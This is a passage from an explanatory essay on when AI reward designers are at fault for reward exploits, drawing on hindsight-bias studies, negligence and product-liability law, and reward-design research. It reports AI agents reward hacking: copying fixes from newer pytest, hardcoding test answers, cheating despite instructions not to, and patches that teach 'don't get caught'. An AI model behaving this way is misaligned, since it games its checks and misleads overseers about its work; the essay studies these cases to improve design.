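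Lunney and Johnson argue that American courts later became too afraid of hindsight. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, required evidence that earlier work had taught, suggested or motivated the combination of ideas in an invention. It justified this partly as a guard against hindsight. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a rigid version of the requirement, while accepting that hindsight does distort judgement. From 2008 to 2010, obviousness still explained slightly less than 20 percent of patent holders' defeats, far less than before the Federal Circuit existed. Lunney and Johnson object that such caution gives full protection to inventions that needed little or none. Critics of AI designers would make a similar mistake if they dismissed every charge of an obvious flaw as hindsight, because they would excuse careless designers along with unlucky ones.

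### Correcting for hindsight

Warning people about the bias does little. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, a third group of students heard the same trial, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these 25 students, 14 (56 percent) held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning. Mandel likewise found that explicit warnings did not help mock jurors in patent cases.

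Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier research reports that urging people to try harder had failed to reduce hindsight bias, and so had rewarding them for unbiased answers. Some studies reduced the bias by making people write down why another outcome could have occurred. The jurors in the Duluth case only had to think about alternatives, which may be why the instruction had no effect. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that would make jurors write the alternatives out. Similarly, a critic of a verifier could list, before reading the patch, the other lines that might have turned out to be the weak one.

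Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007) tested whether legal rules could reduce hindsight bias where warnings had not. The Federal Circuit's requirement did not lead mock jurors to the wrong decisions its critics had feared, but it also did not reduce the bias in the way its supporters usually claimed. The Supreme Court's older framework for judging obviousness did not solve the problem either. Mandel concluded that the only known way to remove the bias was to split the decision, so that people judge what was obvious from the problem and the earlier work before they learn what the inventor did.

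Splitting the decision is hard in a negligence trial because jurors can guess from the trial itself that an accident happened. It is easier for a reward exploit, because the designer can usually recover the verifier exactly as it was at release and give it to reviewers who have not heard of the exploit, with a fixed number of hours to look for flaws. Reviewers would still have an advantage over the designer if they knew that something was wrong, but mixing in several verifiers that nobody has managed to exploit would reduce that advantage.

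### When the outcome is evidence

Changing one's mind after an exploit can be reasonable rather than biased. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who knows of four earlier campaigns exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If that person hears of another Gurkha victory, they can reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances above 50 percent, because the outcome is further evidence of how such campaigns go.

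A critic of a designer often knows less than the designer did, because the critic has seen neither the verifier nor the project's records. To such a critic, the exploit is some evidence that the designer had warning signs and ignored them. The jurors in the Duluth case, by contrast, had heard the same evidence that the city had, so the flood gave them little reason to change their view of what that evidence had shown.

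How much evidence it provides depends on how the exploit came about. As an invented example, suppose every verifier has one flaw, and half of these flaws are easy to find and half are hard. In any week of training, an agent finds an easy flaw with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.05. If the agent exploits the flaw in the first week, the probability that it was an easy one is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

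If the verifier holds for ten weeks and the agent exploits it in the eleventh, the probability is

0.5¹¹ ÷ (0.5¹¹ + 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05) ≈ 0.016

On these figures, the timing of the exploit can move the estimate from 50 percent to 91 percent or to less than 2 percent, a much larger change than the short patch made in the earlier example. Real cases are less clear, because a person reading the verifier may not notice a flaw that an agent finds in a week of constant trial and error. Still, a critic who wants to learn from the outcome should ask how long the verifier lasted and how strong the agent was before asking how many lines the fix took.

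### A later repair as evidence of carelessness

Courts must decide how to treat a repair made after the harm, whether or not they can correct for hindsight. Suppose the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner trains it by rewarding low readings on its dust sensor. The robot learns to push dust into the vent of a floor heater, where the sensor cannot detect it. The dust catches fire and burns a sofa. A week later, the maker sends every robot a two-line update that stops it from pushing dust towards vents. The owner sues the maker and wants to use the update as evidence.

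Baron Bramwell, an English judge, rejected the reasoning behind such a request in *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869). He refused to accept that people must have been foolish before an accident just because "the world gets wiser as it gets older". The update to the robot reflects what its maker learned from the fire.

The official notes to Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence quote Bramwell's remark. Under this rule, the robot's owner could not use the update to prove that the maker was negligent, that the robot or its design was defective, or that it needed a warning. The committee that proposed the rule gave two reasons. The first was Bramwell's point that a repair is not an admission of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents and after accidents the victim caused. The committee conceded that this alone would not justify excluding the evidence, because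 the repair could still have been made due to fault. It gave more weight to the second reason, that courts should not discourage people from making things safer.

Rule 407 excludes some useful evidence because it is meant to encourage repairs, so the exclusion does not imply that a repair has no value as evidence. It is doubtful that the rule leads to more repairs, because few people deciding on a repair are likely to know about it, and a company with thousands of robots in people's homes already has good reason to prevent the next fire.

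The same concern applies to AI developers outside court, perhaps with more force. KernelBench's maintainers published an account of their flawed tasks, and OpenAI published an account of its goblins. Both could have made their changes quietly. If readers treated every such account as an admission of fault, other developers would have a reason to patch silently, and later designers would lose the checklists that make flaws easier to find.

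Under one exception to the rule, a court may admit a repair as evidence that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes this. In a 1961 case about a plane crash, an American appeals court allowed evidence that Boeing had later changed the design of an alternator shaft, because the change showed that a safer design was possible. If the maker of the robot claimed that no change to the software could have prevented the fire, the owner could show the court the two-line patch. The maker can keep the patch out by conceding that the change was possible. The parties would then still have to argue about whether the maker should have known, before the fire, that the robot needed it.

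Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm. If the maker had added the two lines to new robots in January and a robot without them started a fire in March, the rule would not stop the owner from citing the January change in court. That change is better evidence of fault than a repair after the fire, because it suggests that the maker knew about the danger while older robots were still in use.

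In Australia, New South Wales limits what courts can infer from a later fix. Its *Civil Liability Amendment (Personal Responsibility) Act 2002 No 92* added section 5C to the state's *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22*. Under section 5C(c), a later action that would have avoided the risk if taken earlier does not "of itself" create liability or amount to an admission. Section 5C(b) applies the same limit to the fact that doing something differently could have avoided the risk. The robot's owner could use the update as part of a case, but would need other evidence that the maker had been careless.

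Section 5C(a) may matter even more for a one-line patch. It provides that the burden of avoiding a risk includes the burden of avoiding similar risks for which the same person may be responsible. The robot's maker could not have known in advance that vents would be the problem, so it would have had to think about stairwells, open fireplaces, gaps under doors and every other place where dust can disappear from a sensor. In the earlier example of a verifier with 200 possible weak points, a critic who applied section 5C(a) would have to count the 33 hours needed to guard them all, not the ten minutes needed to guard one.

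### When a cheap fix helps the claimant

A cheap fix matters more in American law on defective products. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised this law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under its test, which many but not all American courts follow, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks by adopting a "reasonable alternative design", and if omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe.

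Under this test, the claimant usually has to show that a better design was available at the time of sale and would not have cost too much. Rule 407 generally prevents the robot's owner from using the maker's own two-line update to prove the defect, but an expert witness can propose the same change as an alternative design. The ease of the fix then helps the owner, because the maker would struggle to argue that adding two lines was too expensive.

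Even when a fix is easy, the court also considers how it would affect the rest of the product. A robot that stays away from every vent may leave part of the floor dirty, much as process isolation in KernelBench interfered with honest kernels. The test also covers only foreseeable risks. If nobody could reasonably have expected a vacuum cleaner to hide dust in a heater, an easy two-line fix does not make its design defective.

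### The European rule on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but it excludes professional data and property used only for professional purposes. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It would cover the burnt sofa but not the hours that a research team lost to an exploited benchmark.

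The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that had to be corrected. The text published in November 2024 gave 9 December, while the previous directive covered only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the 9 to an 8, and the correction appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026. A reader who compared the two articles could have found the gap in a few minutes, yet it got through the checks on a major piece of legislation.

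The European rule on later fixes resembles Bramwell's view. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one, or an update, came out afterwards. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the text (Council of the European Union, 2024), supplying an update should not by itself lead to the conclusion that the previous version was defective. Courts should take a recall or similar safety measure into account, but it does not create a presumption that the product was defective. The robot's owner therefore cannot win just by pointing to the update. The fire itself is a stronger argument, since people are entitled to expect that a vacuum cleaner will not burn their furniture.

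Under Article 11(1)(e), the maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. This is hard to prove because the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. According to the Council of the European Union's recitals, that means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular maker knew. How much effort the search would have taken doesn't matter. The designer without a checklist in the earlier example was not at fault for skipping a 400-hour search, but if the flaw had been in a consumer product and had caused an injury, the defence would probably fail, because that search would have revealed it. Member states may also remove the defence, within limits, so that a maker is liable even for defects that nobody could have found.

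The recitals are stricter still for products that learn. Under them, a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for any harm that results. That fits the vacuum cleaner well if it keeps learning in people's homes, so its maker would be unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that it had never imagined the trick with the vent.

The European Union's directive also makes it easier to find out what a designer did before the harm. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For a trained product, this could include records of the tests the manufacturer ran and the problems its staff noticed. Such records would be much better evidence than the update of whether the harm was foreseeable.

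### Why the rules differ

The rules treat the same two-line update differently because they serve different purposes. Rule 407 is mainly meant to encourage repairs, so it keeps the update from the jury even though the update may have some value as evidence. Section 5C is meant to prevent a bad inference, so it lets the court hear about the update but does not let the update alone establish liability. The American test for design defects compares the product with a better one that the seller could have sold, so a cheap improvement is bound to count. The European directive determines who should pay when a product turns out to be unsafe, and a manufacturer can be liable under it even after taking reasonable care.

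A verdict under one rule therefore does not automatically settle another question. If a court in the European Union held the robot's maker liable, this would show that the robot was unsafe and that the defect was probably discoverable, but not that a reasonable designer would have discovered it. Public arguments about AI failures often go straight from "the system was defective and the fix was trivial" to "the developers were careless". That conclusion is about the developers' conduct, so it also needs evidence of what they could have known.

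The position changes once the designer knows about the exploit, because no search is needed and the precaution costs only as much as the patch. Under Article 11(1)(c) of the European directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2)(c) removes that defence if the defect is a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe and the updates were within the manufacturer's control. According to the directive's recitals, this creates no general duty to supply updates, and the manufacturer is not liable on this ground if the owner fails to install one.

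Suppose the maker of the robot hears in January that one machine has been hiding dust in a vent. It writes the two-line fix the same day but does not release it until June, and in March another robot sets fire to a living room. By March the maker can no longer say, as it could in January, that it had not known which two lines to write, because it has already written them.

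## Would another competent designer have caught it?

Looking at how other competent designers handle the same kind of task is one way to judge whether a designer should have foreseen an exploit that nobody has reported yet.

### The substitution test

Accident investigators already ask this sort of question about pilots, nurses and control-room operators. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, recommends a "substitution test", which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone from the same field, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place, and asks whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given what the people involved could see at the time. If the answer is no, Johnston held, blaming the person only hides weaknesses in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would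 not have made a similar mistake.

Failing the test does not prove negligence. In Reason's decision tree, the investigator next asks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error, and considers negligence possible only if none of these does. Vietnam Airlines and NHS Improvement, an English health service body, include the test in their guidance on unsafe acts.

Pilots often have only seconds to react, while a designer usually has days or months and can test a reward before using it. A substitute designer could therefore have done better either by writing a different line or by checking the same line afterwards. Most programmers would probably have timed KernelBench's submissions with `time.perf_counter`, as its designers did. It is less clear that most would have published the verifier without asking anyone to attack it.

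The answer also depends on who counts as a peer. In *Just culture*, Dekker objects to the idea of a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable acts, arguing that culpable acts have no fixed properties, so what matters is who has the power to draw the line. A panel of machine learning researchers might forgive the KernelBench timer even if a panel of security engineers would not.

Even with clear definitions, people disagree about blame. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers and journalists. The viewers classified each act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Only 48.4 percent of their answers matched the classification the researchers had fixed in advance, when random guessing would have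 matched about a third. That classification was a consensus within the research team, so it could be wrong too. Giving many designers the same task and counting how many get it wrong is better than asking peers what they think they would have done.

### Thirty designers and one small task

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

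The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes hungry again as soon as it stops eating. At every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

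Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A correct reward, 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, followed directly from the aim, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added other incentives, such as a reward for not being thirsty. Sixteen of the 30 (53 percent) submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best behaviour under that reward did not achieve the best result on the real aim.

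One participant's reward shows the typical error.

| State | Participant's reward | A correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the states from worst to best, and the ranking sounds sensible. But an agent adds up its rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. An agent that has just drunk walks to the food without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back. It earns

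9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

over 28 steps. If it had stayed at the water and kept drinking, it would have earned 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, assuming that drinking keeps thirst away. The trip was also a lucky one, because the agent has only a 39 percent chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. Under this reward, the best thing for the agent to do is drink for ever and never eat.

Most participants (83 percent) made comments ranking the states this way, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. One participant explained aloud that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water collecting that reward instead of looking for food. Yet the same participant wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite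 corners.

The study also found that designers fit a reward too closely to the algorithm they are using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a million training steps with an algorithm called DDQN, compared with 1,031 for the reward they submitted. A designer who tests a reward with one algorithm may therefore learn little about how it will work with another.

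The designer of the drink-for-ever reward is hardly to blame by Johnston's test, since most of the other participants ranked the states the same way. The correct reward was only four numbers long, but more than half of the participants submitted one that did not have the same effect.

But the participants may not be a fair sample of competent designers. Seven were advanced undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a class covering reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. They had an hour and could win at most $10 for a good result. On the other hand, the task was far simpler than most real ones, and the participants knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve.

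### Mistakes in published rewards

Researchers with more time and experience make similar mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. In 13, the reward clearly gave points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, in addition to or instead of good outcomes. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably.

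Knox and colleagues also devised eight simple checks for rewards. Most of the published rewards failed the first three, and on some checks all of them failed. The researchers write that they do not seek to condemn the earlier work, which they call excellent in many regards. They also point out that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning has only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no measure of performance is available. In Reason's decision tree, that would count as a deficiency in training and shift some blame away from the individual.

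*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write rewards for simulated robots and revise them after seeing the results. The researchers tested some of the trained robots on HumanoidBench, a 2024 benchmark with its own rewards for tasks such as walking and crawling. On those two tasks, nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75 percent on the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged the movement unnatural in all nine, with some robots flailing their limbs wildly.

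That result alone is weak evidence against the benchmark's rewards. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, so the low-scoring robots mostly moved strangely too. The researchers also scripted two policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much reward as the nine. Rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling, so the benchmark's designers had left a real gap in its rewards.

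These studies show that competent people often write flawed rewards, but not that the flaws are hard to detect. One check from Knox and colleagues is to take two runs, where people agree on which is better, and see whether that run gets the higher reward. For Hungry Thirsty, this means comparing the total reward for a trip to the food with the total for an equal time spent drinking, which takes a few minutes to calculate. Even if nearly everyone would at first write the reward that favours drinking forever, anyone who made this comparison would notice the problem.

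### How much must a designer foresee?

When a designer says nobody could have predicted a particular exploit and a critic replies that everyone knew something like it would happen, they can often both be right, because they are describing the same event at different levels of generality.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool. The agent installed pytest 5.4.3, a newer version in which the developers had already fixed the bug, and read the source code to see how. Xiaomi calls the general problem "solution leakage". The table describes the exploit at three levels.

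| Description | Could a competent designer have expected it? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs pytest 5.4.3 and reads the fix | Probably not by this exact route | Block that installation |
| The agent gets a published solution from outside the task | Yes | Cut off the network and delete later versions of the code |
| The agent earns the reward without doing the task | Yes, with almost any reward | Nothing specific |

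"Solution leakage" is the most useful description because it is specific enough for a designer to choose a precaution, and general enough that the designer does not have to predict how the solution will leak. The pytest description is too narrow to be fair to critics, because almost every exploit is a surprise in its details. The broadest description is unfair to designers, because every designer knows that reward exploits exist, but knowing this does not help them choose a precaution.

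Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose there are 100 ways to reach a published solution, and the agent has an independent 1 percent chance of using each one during training. The probability that it uses at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a leak would spoil 500 hours of work, the expected loss is 5 hours from the pytest route alone and about 317 hours from all 100 routes. Spending 20 hours isolating the agent from the network is clearly worthwhile, though it would be excessive if pytest were the only route.

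Reason describes a kind of negligence that fits this case. Someone points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger, believing it is empty. If any reasonable person would have realised that it might be loaded, the shooter was negligent about that circumstance, whether or not they expected any harm. Similarly, the designer of a coding task can be negligent without having imagined an agent installing pytest 5.4.3, if a reasonable designer would have realised that the answer was on the internet and that the agent could reach it.

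A critic could abuse this argument by inventing a flaw class after an exploit appears. When a submission to KernelBench slowed down the reference program to make itself look fast, a critic could have called "interfering with the baseline" an obvious danger. A fair test is whether someone had described the class, and a precaution against it, before the designer released the verifier. The 1999 proof about potential-based bonuses passes this test for agents that collect reward by going in circles, and so do the eight checks that Knox and colleagues published in 2021.

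### Known weaknesses in coding tasks

Tests that accept wrong solutions are a well-documented flaw in coding tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how common this flaw still is. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and asked language models for solutions that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing solution and compared its behaviour with the official solution's.

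Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit in 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent). Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an exploit in 57.8 percent of the tasks, averaged over three runs. One of Sonnet 4's solutions set the required encryption variables only for the exact file names in the test.

These rates probably overstate the danger in training. The attackers saw the first 30 lines of the official solution, and Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8 to 32.0 percent without them. Some solutions that behave differently from the official one may also be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the original 57.8 percent to 21.8 percent.

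Wrong solutions have earned rewards in real training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 recorded runs used to train a coding model, all chosen because the tests passed. Rajan checked 873 runs whose solutions differed from the official ones, and a model that reviewed the evidence judged 60 of them (6.9 percent) to be wrong. In one, the agent's code checked for the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a table.

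None of this should have surprised people who built these environments recently. Rajan cites several earlier studies of solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests but behave differently from the official solutions. Rajan also cites BenchJack, an audit that sorted the flaws of ten agent benchmarks into eight classes. Checking was also cheap. The model fees for all of Rajan's SWE-bench checks came to $14.36, or about 29 cents per task.

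Closing the flaws is harder than these prices suggest. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another coding benchmark, spent 404 hours of engineers' time on repairs, and they repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks. When Rajan attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, 23 still had an exploit. In one, a program meant to rewrite database queries could pass with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Repairs can also make a benchmark reject correct solutions. When Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also rejected the official solution.

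The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 knew about this kind of flaw, looked for it and still missed many cases. Designers have a duty to look for well-known kinds of flaws, but those who look properly are not at fault merely because they miss some.

Rajan's own work is another example. A script was supposed to apply each exploit to a project's code and then run the tests. If part of the change did not fit, the script dropped that part and ran the tests anyway, without reporting an error. The fix was simply to make the script stop when a change did not apply in full. Rajan was auditing other people's verifiers at the time and would count as competent by most standards, yet still made an error of the same general kind.

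Some designers do much better. Rajan set an agent to attack Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, for up to an hour per task, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks that finished. Scientific results may be easier to check than software, so the comparison with SWE-bench is not exact, but the result shows that exploitable verifiers can be avoided.

### What one developer does before training

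Xiaomi's report shows how much precautions had improved by October 2026. Before training its MiMo-V2.6 models on coding tasks, the company deleted build logs, leftover solutions, compiled files and caches that might reveal an answer. It removed every later version of each project from the stored history and cut the agents off from the network. It also told the agents not to look up existing solutions.

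Most of these measures protect against a whole class of flaws. An agent without network access cannot install a newer pytest, download the corrected file or read the discussion of the bug, so Xiaomi did not need to predict which of these it would try. The company had reason to be careful, because its models had tended to exploit rewards in early experiments and it spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model alone.

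Xiaomi then used a "hack agent" to attack the prepared tasks, giving it examples of known exploits and telling it to look for new ones too. The agent found many that the company had not seen in training or covered in its clean-up. Xiaomi repaired the tasks and repeated the attack until the agent found nothing more. During training, staff continued to audit the agents' work, and an automated grader cancelled the reward for any confirmed exploit. The share of runs with a confirmed exploit stayed below 2 percent.

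Xiaomi's account makes it harder for a company of similar size to argue that no developer could reasonably have tried to exploit its own tasks before training on them. It does not establish what every developer is obliged to do, because a university group with a small budget may not be able to do as much and usually has less at stake.

Designers can also get this kind of help with rewards that have no tests to attack. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe reward design as a cycle in which a designer writes a reward, meets an unexpected situation where it fails, and revises it. Their method looks for situations where the current reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, it improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. The method still needs a simulator that can produce the situations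 that matter.

### When nobody takes the precaution

A designer who skips a check passes the substitution test if most other designers skip it too. That seems too generous, because designers could then excuse any careless practice that was common in their profession.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this excuse in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when the barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a reliable radio. Petersen recounts in *The T.J. Hooper* that four other tugs in the area did have radios, heard the storm warnings and took shelter.

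Only one tug company supplied radios at the time, according to the part of the opinion reproduced in Whitney's *Economics 319*, and the others relied on sets that belonged to the crew. The court noted that an adequate radio cost little and offered great protection. It accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists later decisions that still quote the court's statement that, for some precautions, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

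The case also shows how specifically a designer needs to foresee a danger. The tugs' owner could not have predicted that particular storm, but storms were a known danger and a radio would have warned the crews of most of them. Similarly, a designer who cuts off the network does not need to know which website the agent would have visited.

However, the court did not require anyone to invent a new device. Working radios were on sale, and other tugs were already using them. A designer who skips a check that others have published and used is in a similar position to the tugs' owner, but that comparison doesn't apply to a designer whose verifier is beaten by an entirely new kind of attack.

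The substitution test is still useful after *The T. J. Hooper* because it helps show who should answer for the omission. A designer who skips a check that everyone else makes is the natural person to blame. If nobody makes the check, the case for holding the organisation responsible is stronger, since it could have required the check and allowed time for it.

### When an easy fix does suggest fault

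An easy fix is good evidence of fault when the exploit belongs to an already documented class of flaw, a simple check would probably have revealed it, and the designer made no such check. The designer's best remaining defence would be that checking was pointless because nothing could be done about the flaw, and the easy fix rules that out.

Suppose a company trains an agent on old bug reports at the end of 2026, leaves the network open, and never asks a model to attack the tasks. The agent learns to install newer versions of the software and copy the fixes from them, and the company stops it by changing one line in the settings. Solution leakage was already a known problem, and an attack on a sample of the tasks would have cost a few dollars.

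Now suppose another company had isolated its agents, attacked its own tasks and fixed the exploits it found, but had missed a copy of the answer in an unusual cache. Deleting the file takes one command, so the fix is just as easy. But another competent designer who took the same precautions could well have missed the file too.

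## What do agents do after one exploit is closed?

After a patch, the agent usually keeps looking for a high reward. It may turn next to another exploit if that exploit yields more reward than doing the task as intended. Whether a second exploit shows that the designer was careless from the start depends on why it appeared, though it can look like proof to a critic.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

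*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, tells a story in which each patch stops one of an AI's plans but leaves in place the goal that made the plan attractive. Programmers give the AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but when they make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans to invent a new one. When they penalise forcing any drug on people, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, and later running advertisements for heroin.

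The argument can be put as a maximisation. Let S be the set of strategies the agent can find, and R(*s*) the reward that strategy *s* earns. An agent that maximises its reward chooses

*s*₁ = the *s* in S with the highest R(*s*)

If a patch blocks a set of strategies B, the agent chooses

*s*₂ = the *s* in S but outside B with the highest R(*s*)

R is the same in both lines, so the patch does not change the ranking of the remaining strategies. The agent takes the highest-ranked one.

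The formula implies only that *s*₂ has the next highest score, not that it resembles *s*₁. The new strategy will be similar to the old one only if similar strategies tend to earn similar rewards. They often do, because whatever made the blocked strategy score highly is usually true of others like it. For example, cocaine produces happy brain states for much the same reason that heroin does.

Yudkowsky expected the problem only when the agent is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too complicated for the designer to list every strategy close to the forbidden one, and the designer can't state exactly what counts as success. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can safely ban playing in the centre, because anyone can check that no other square is almost the centre. In chess, designers don't need endless patches to define good play, because the rules define a win exactly.

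The boat race on a small grid is nearly as easy to check as tic-tac-toe. Suppose the designer tries to stop the boat from stepping on and off one arrow by giving no reward for entering the same arrow twice in a row. The nearest alternative is to shuttle between two neighbouring arrows separated by a plain cell. One round trip takes six moves and earns 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 points, while six moves of a lap earn 3 × 3 − 6 = 3. The ban works, and a designer could confirm this with pencil and paper. In the original video game, a ban on hitting the same three targets repeatedly would be much harder to trust, because the course has other targets and the boat can reach them in many ways.

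### A worked example

Suppose an agent can find four strategies, with these invented scores:

| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Exploit A | 100 |
| Exploit B | 95 |
| Honest work | 80 |
| Exploit C | 70 |

The agent starts with exploit A. If the designer blocks A, the agent moves to B, and if the designer blocks B as well, it does the honest work. The agent never uses exploit C, although it is a real flaw, because honest work scores higher. If each patch closes one exploit, the designer needs one patch for each exploit that outscores honest work, which here means two.

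That number can change even if nobody edits the reward.

| Change | Exploits that outscore honest work | Patches needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 2 |
| A more capable agent finds exploit D, worth 90 | A, B, D | 3 |
| The agent improves at the task, and honest work scores 97 | A | 1 |
| The task gets harder, and honest work scores 60 | A, B, C | 3 |

Greater capability can raise or lower the number of exploits worth using, because a stronger agent finds more of them but may also do the honest work well enough to need fewer. The evidence is mixed. Rogero cites a report from the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. Results on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, while results on another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite.

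The designer may also penalise an exploit instead of blocking it. A 10-point penalty on A would leave it worth 90, so the agent would move to B, then return to A once the designer blocked B. The penalty has to be more than 20 points to make A worse than honest work. A clumsy patch can also make honest work less attractive. If blocking A and B made the task so awkward that honest work scored only 65, the agent would turn to C, which had been harmless until then.

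Other patches change R itself. Rewarding the boat for net progress does this, and it also covers loops the designer never thought of. Such a patch can close A, B and any number of similar exploits at once.

A real agent has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, rather than choosing from a complete list. Suppose that, after the patch to A, the agent stumbles on B once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of showing B, so the designer would probably conclude that the patch had worked. But a training run of a million attempts would contain about 100 examples of B, each with a reward of 95.

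### Learning from the patches

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, suggested that an agent might learn what its patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and the designer adds a new ban each time. Armstrong proposed treating the bans as examples from which the robot could infer that it should not break vases. With enough varied patches, an agent might work out restrictions that nobody had given it, such as not imprisoning small children.

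In the vase example, "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a learning system that favours simple rules may well learn it. In other cases the wrong rule is just as simple, which makes the right one harder to learn. If a designer penalises an agent whenever somebody catches it cheating, "don't get caught" fits the examples as well as "don't cheat". Armstrong had a similar worry, that the agent would learn to manipulate the person who supplies the patches.

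An agent may also understand the general rule and still not follow it. Rogero reproduces figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how often a model cheated under differently worded instructions. With the original wording, it cheated 80 percent of the time. Adding a request not to reward hack lowered this to 70 percent, while a request to use only the methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent. These differences may be partly due to chance, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the cheating.

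### Eurisko

An early case of a program beating a patch comes from a game. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his own program, Eurisko, to enter a tournament in which players designed fleets of warships under long, complicated rules. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program varied the designs, fought simulated battles between them, and turned the results into rules of thumb for the next designs. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports about 10,000 battles.

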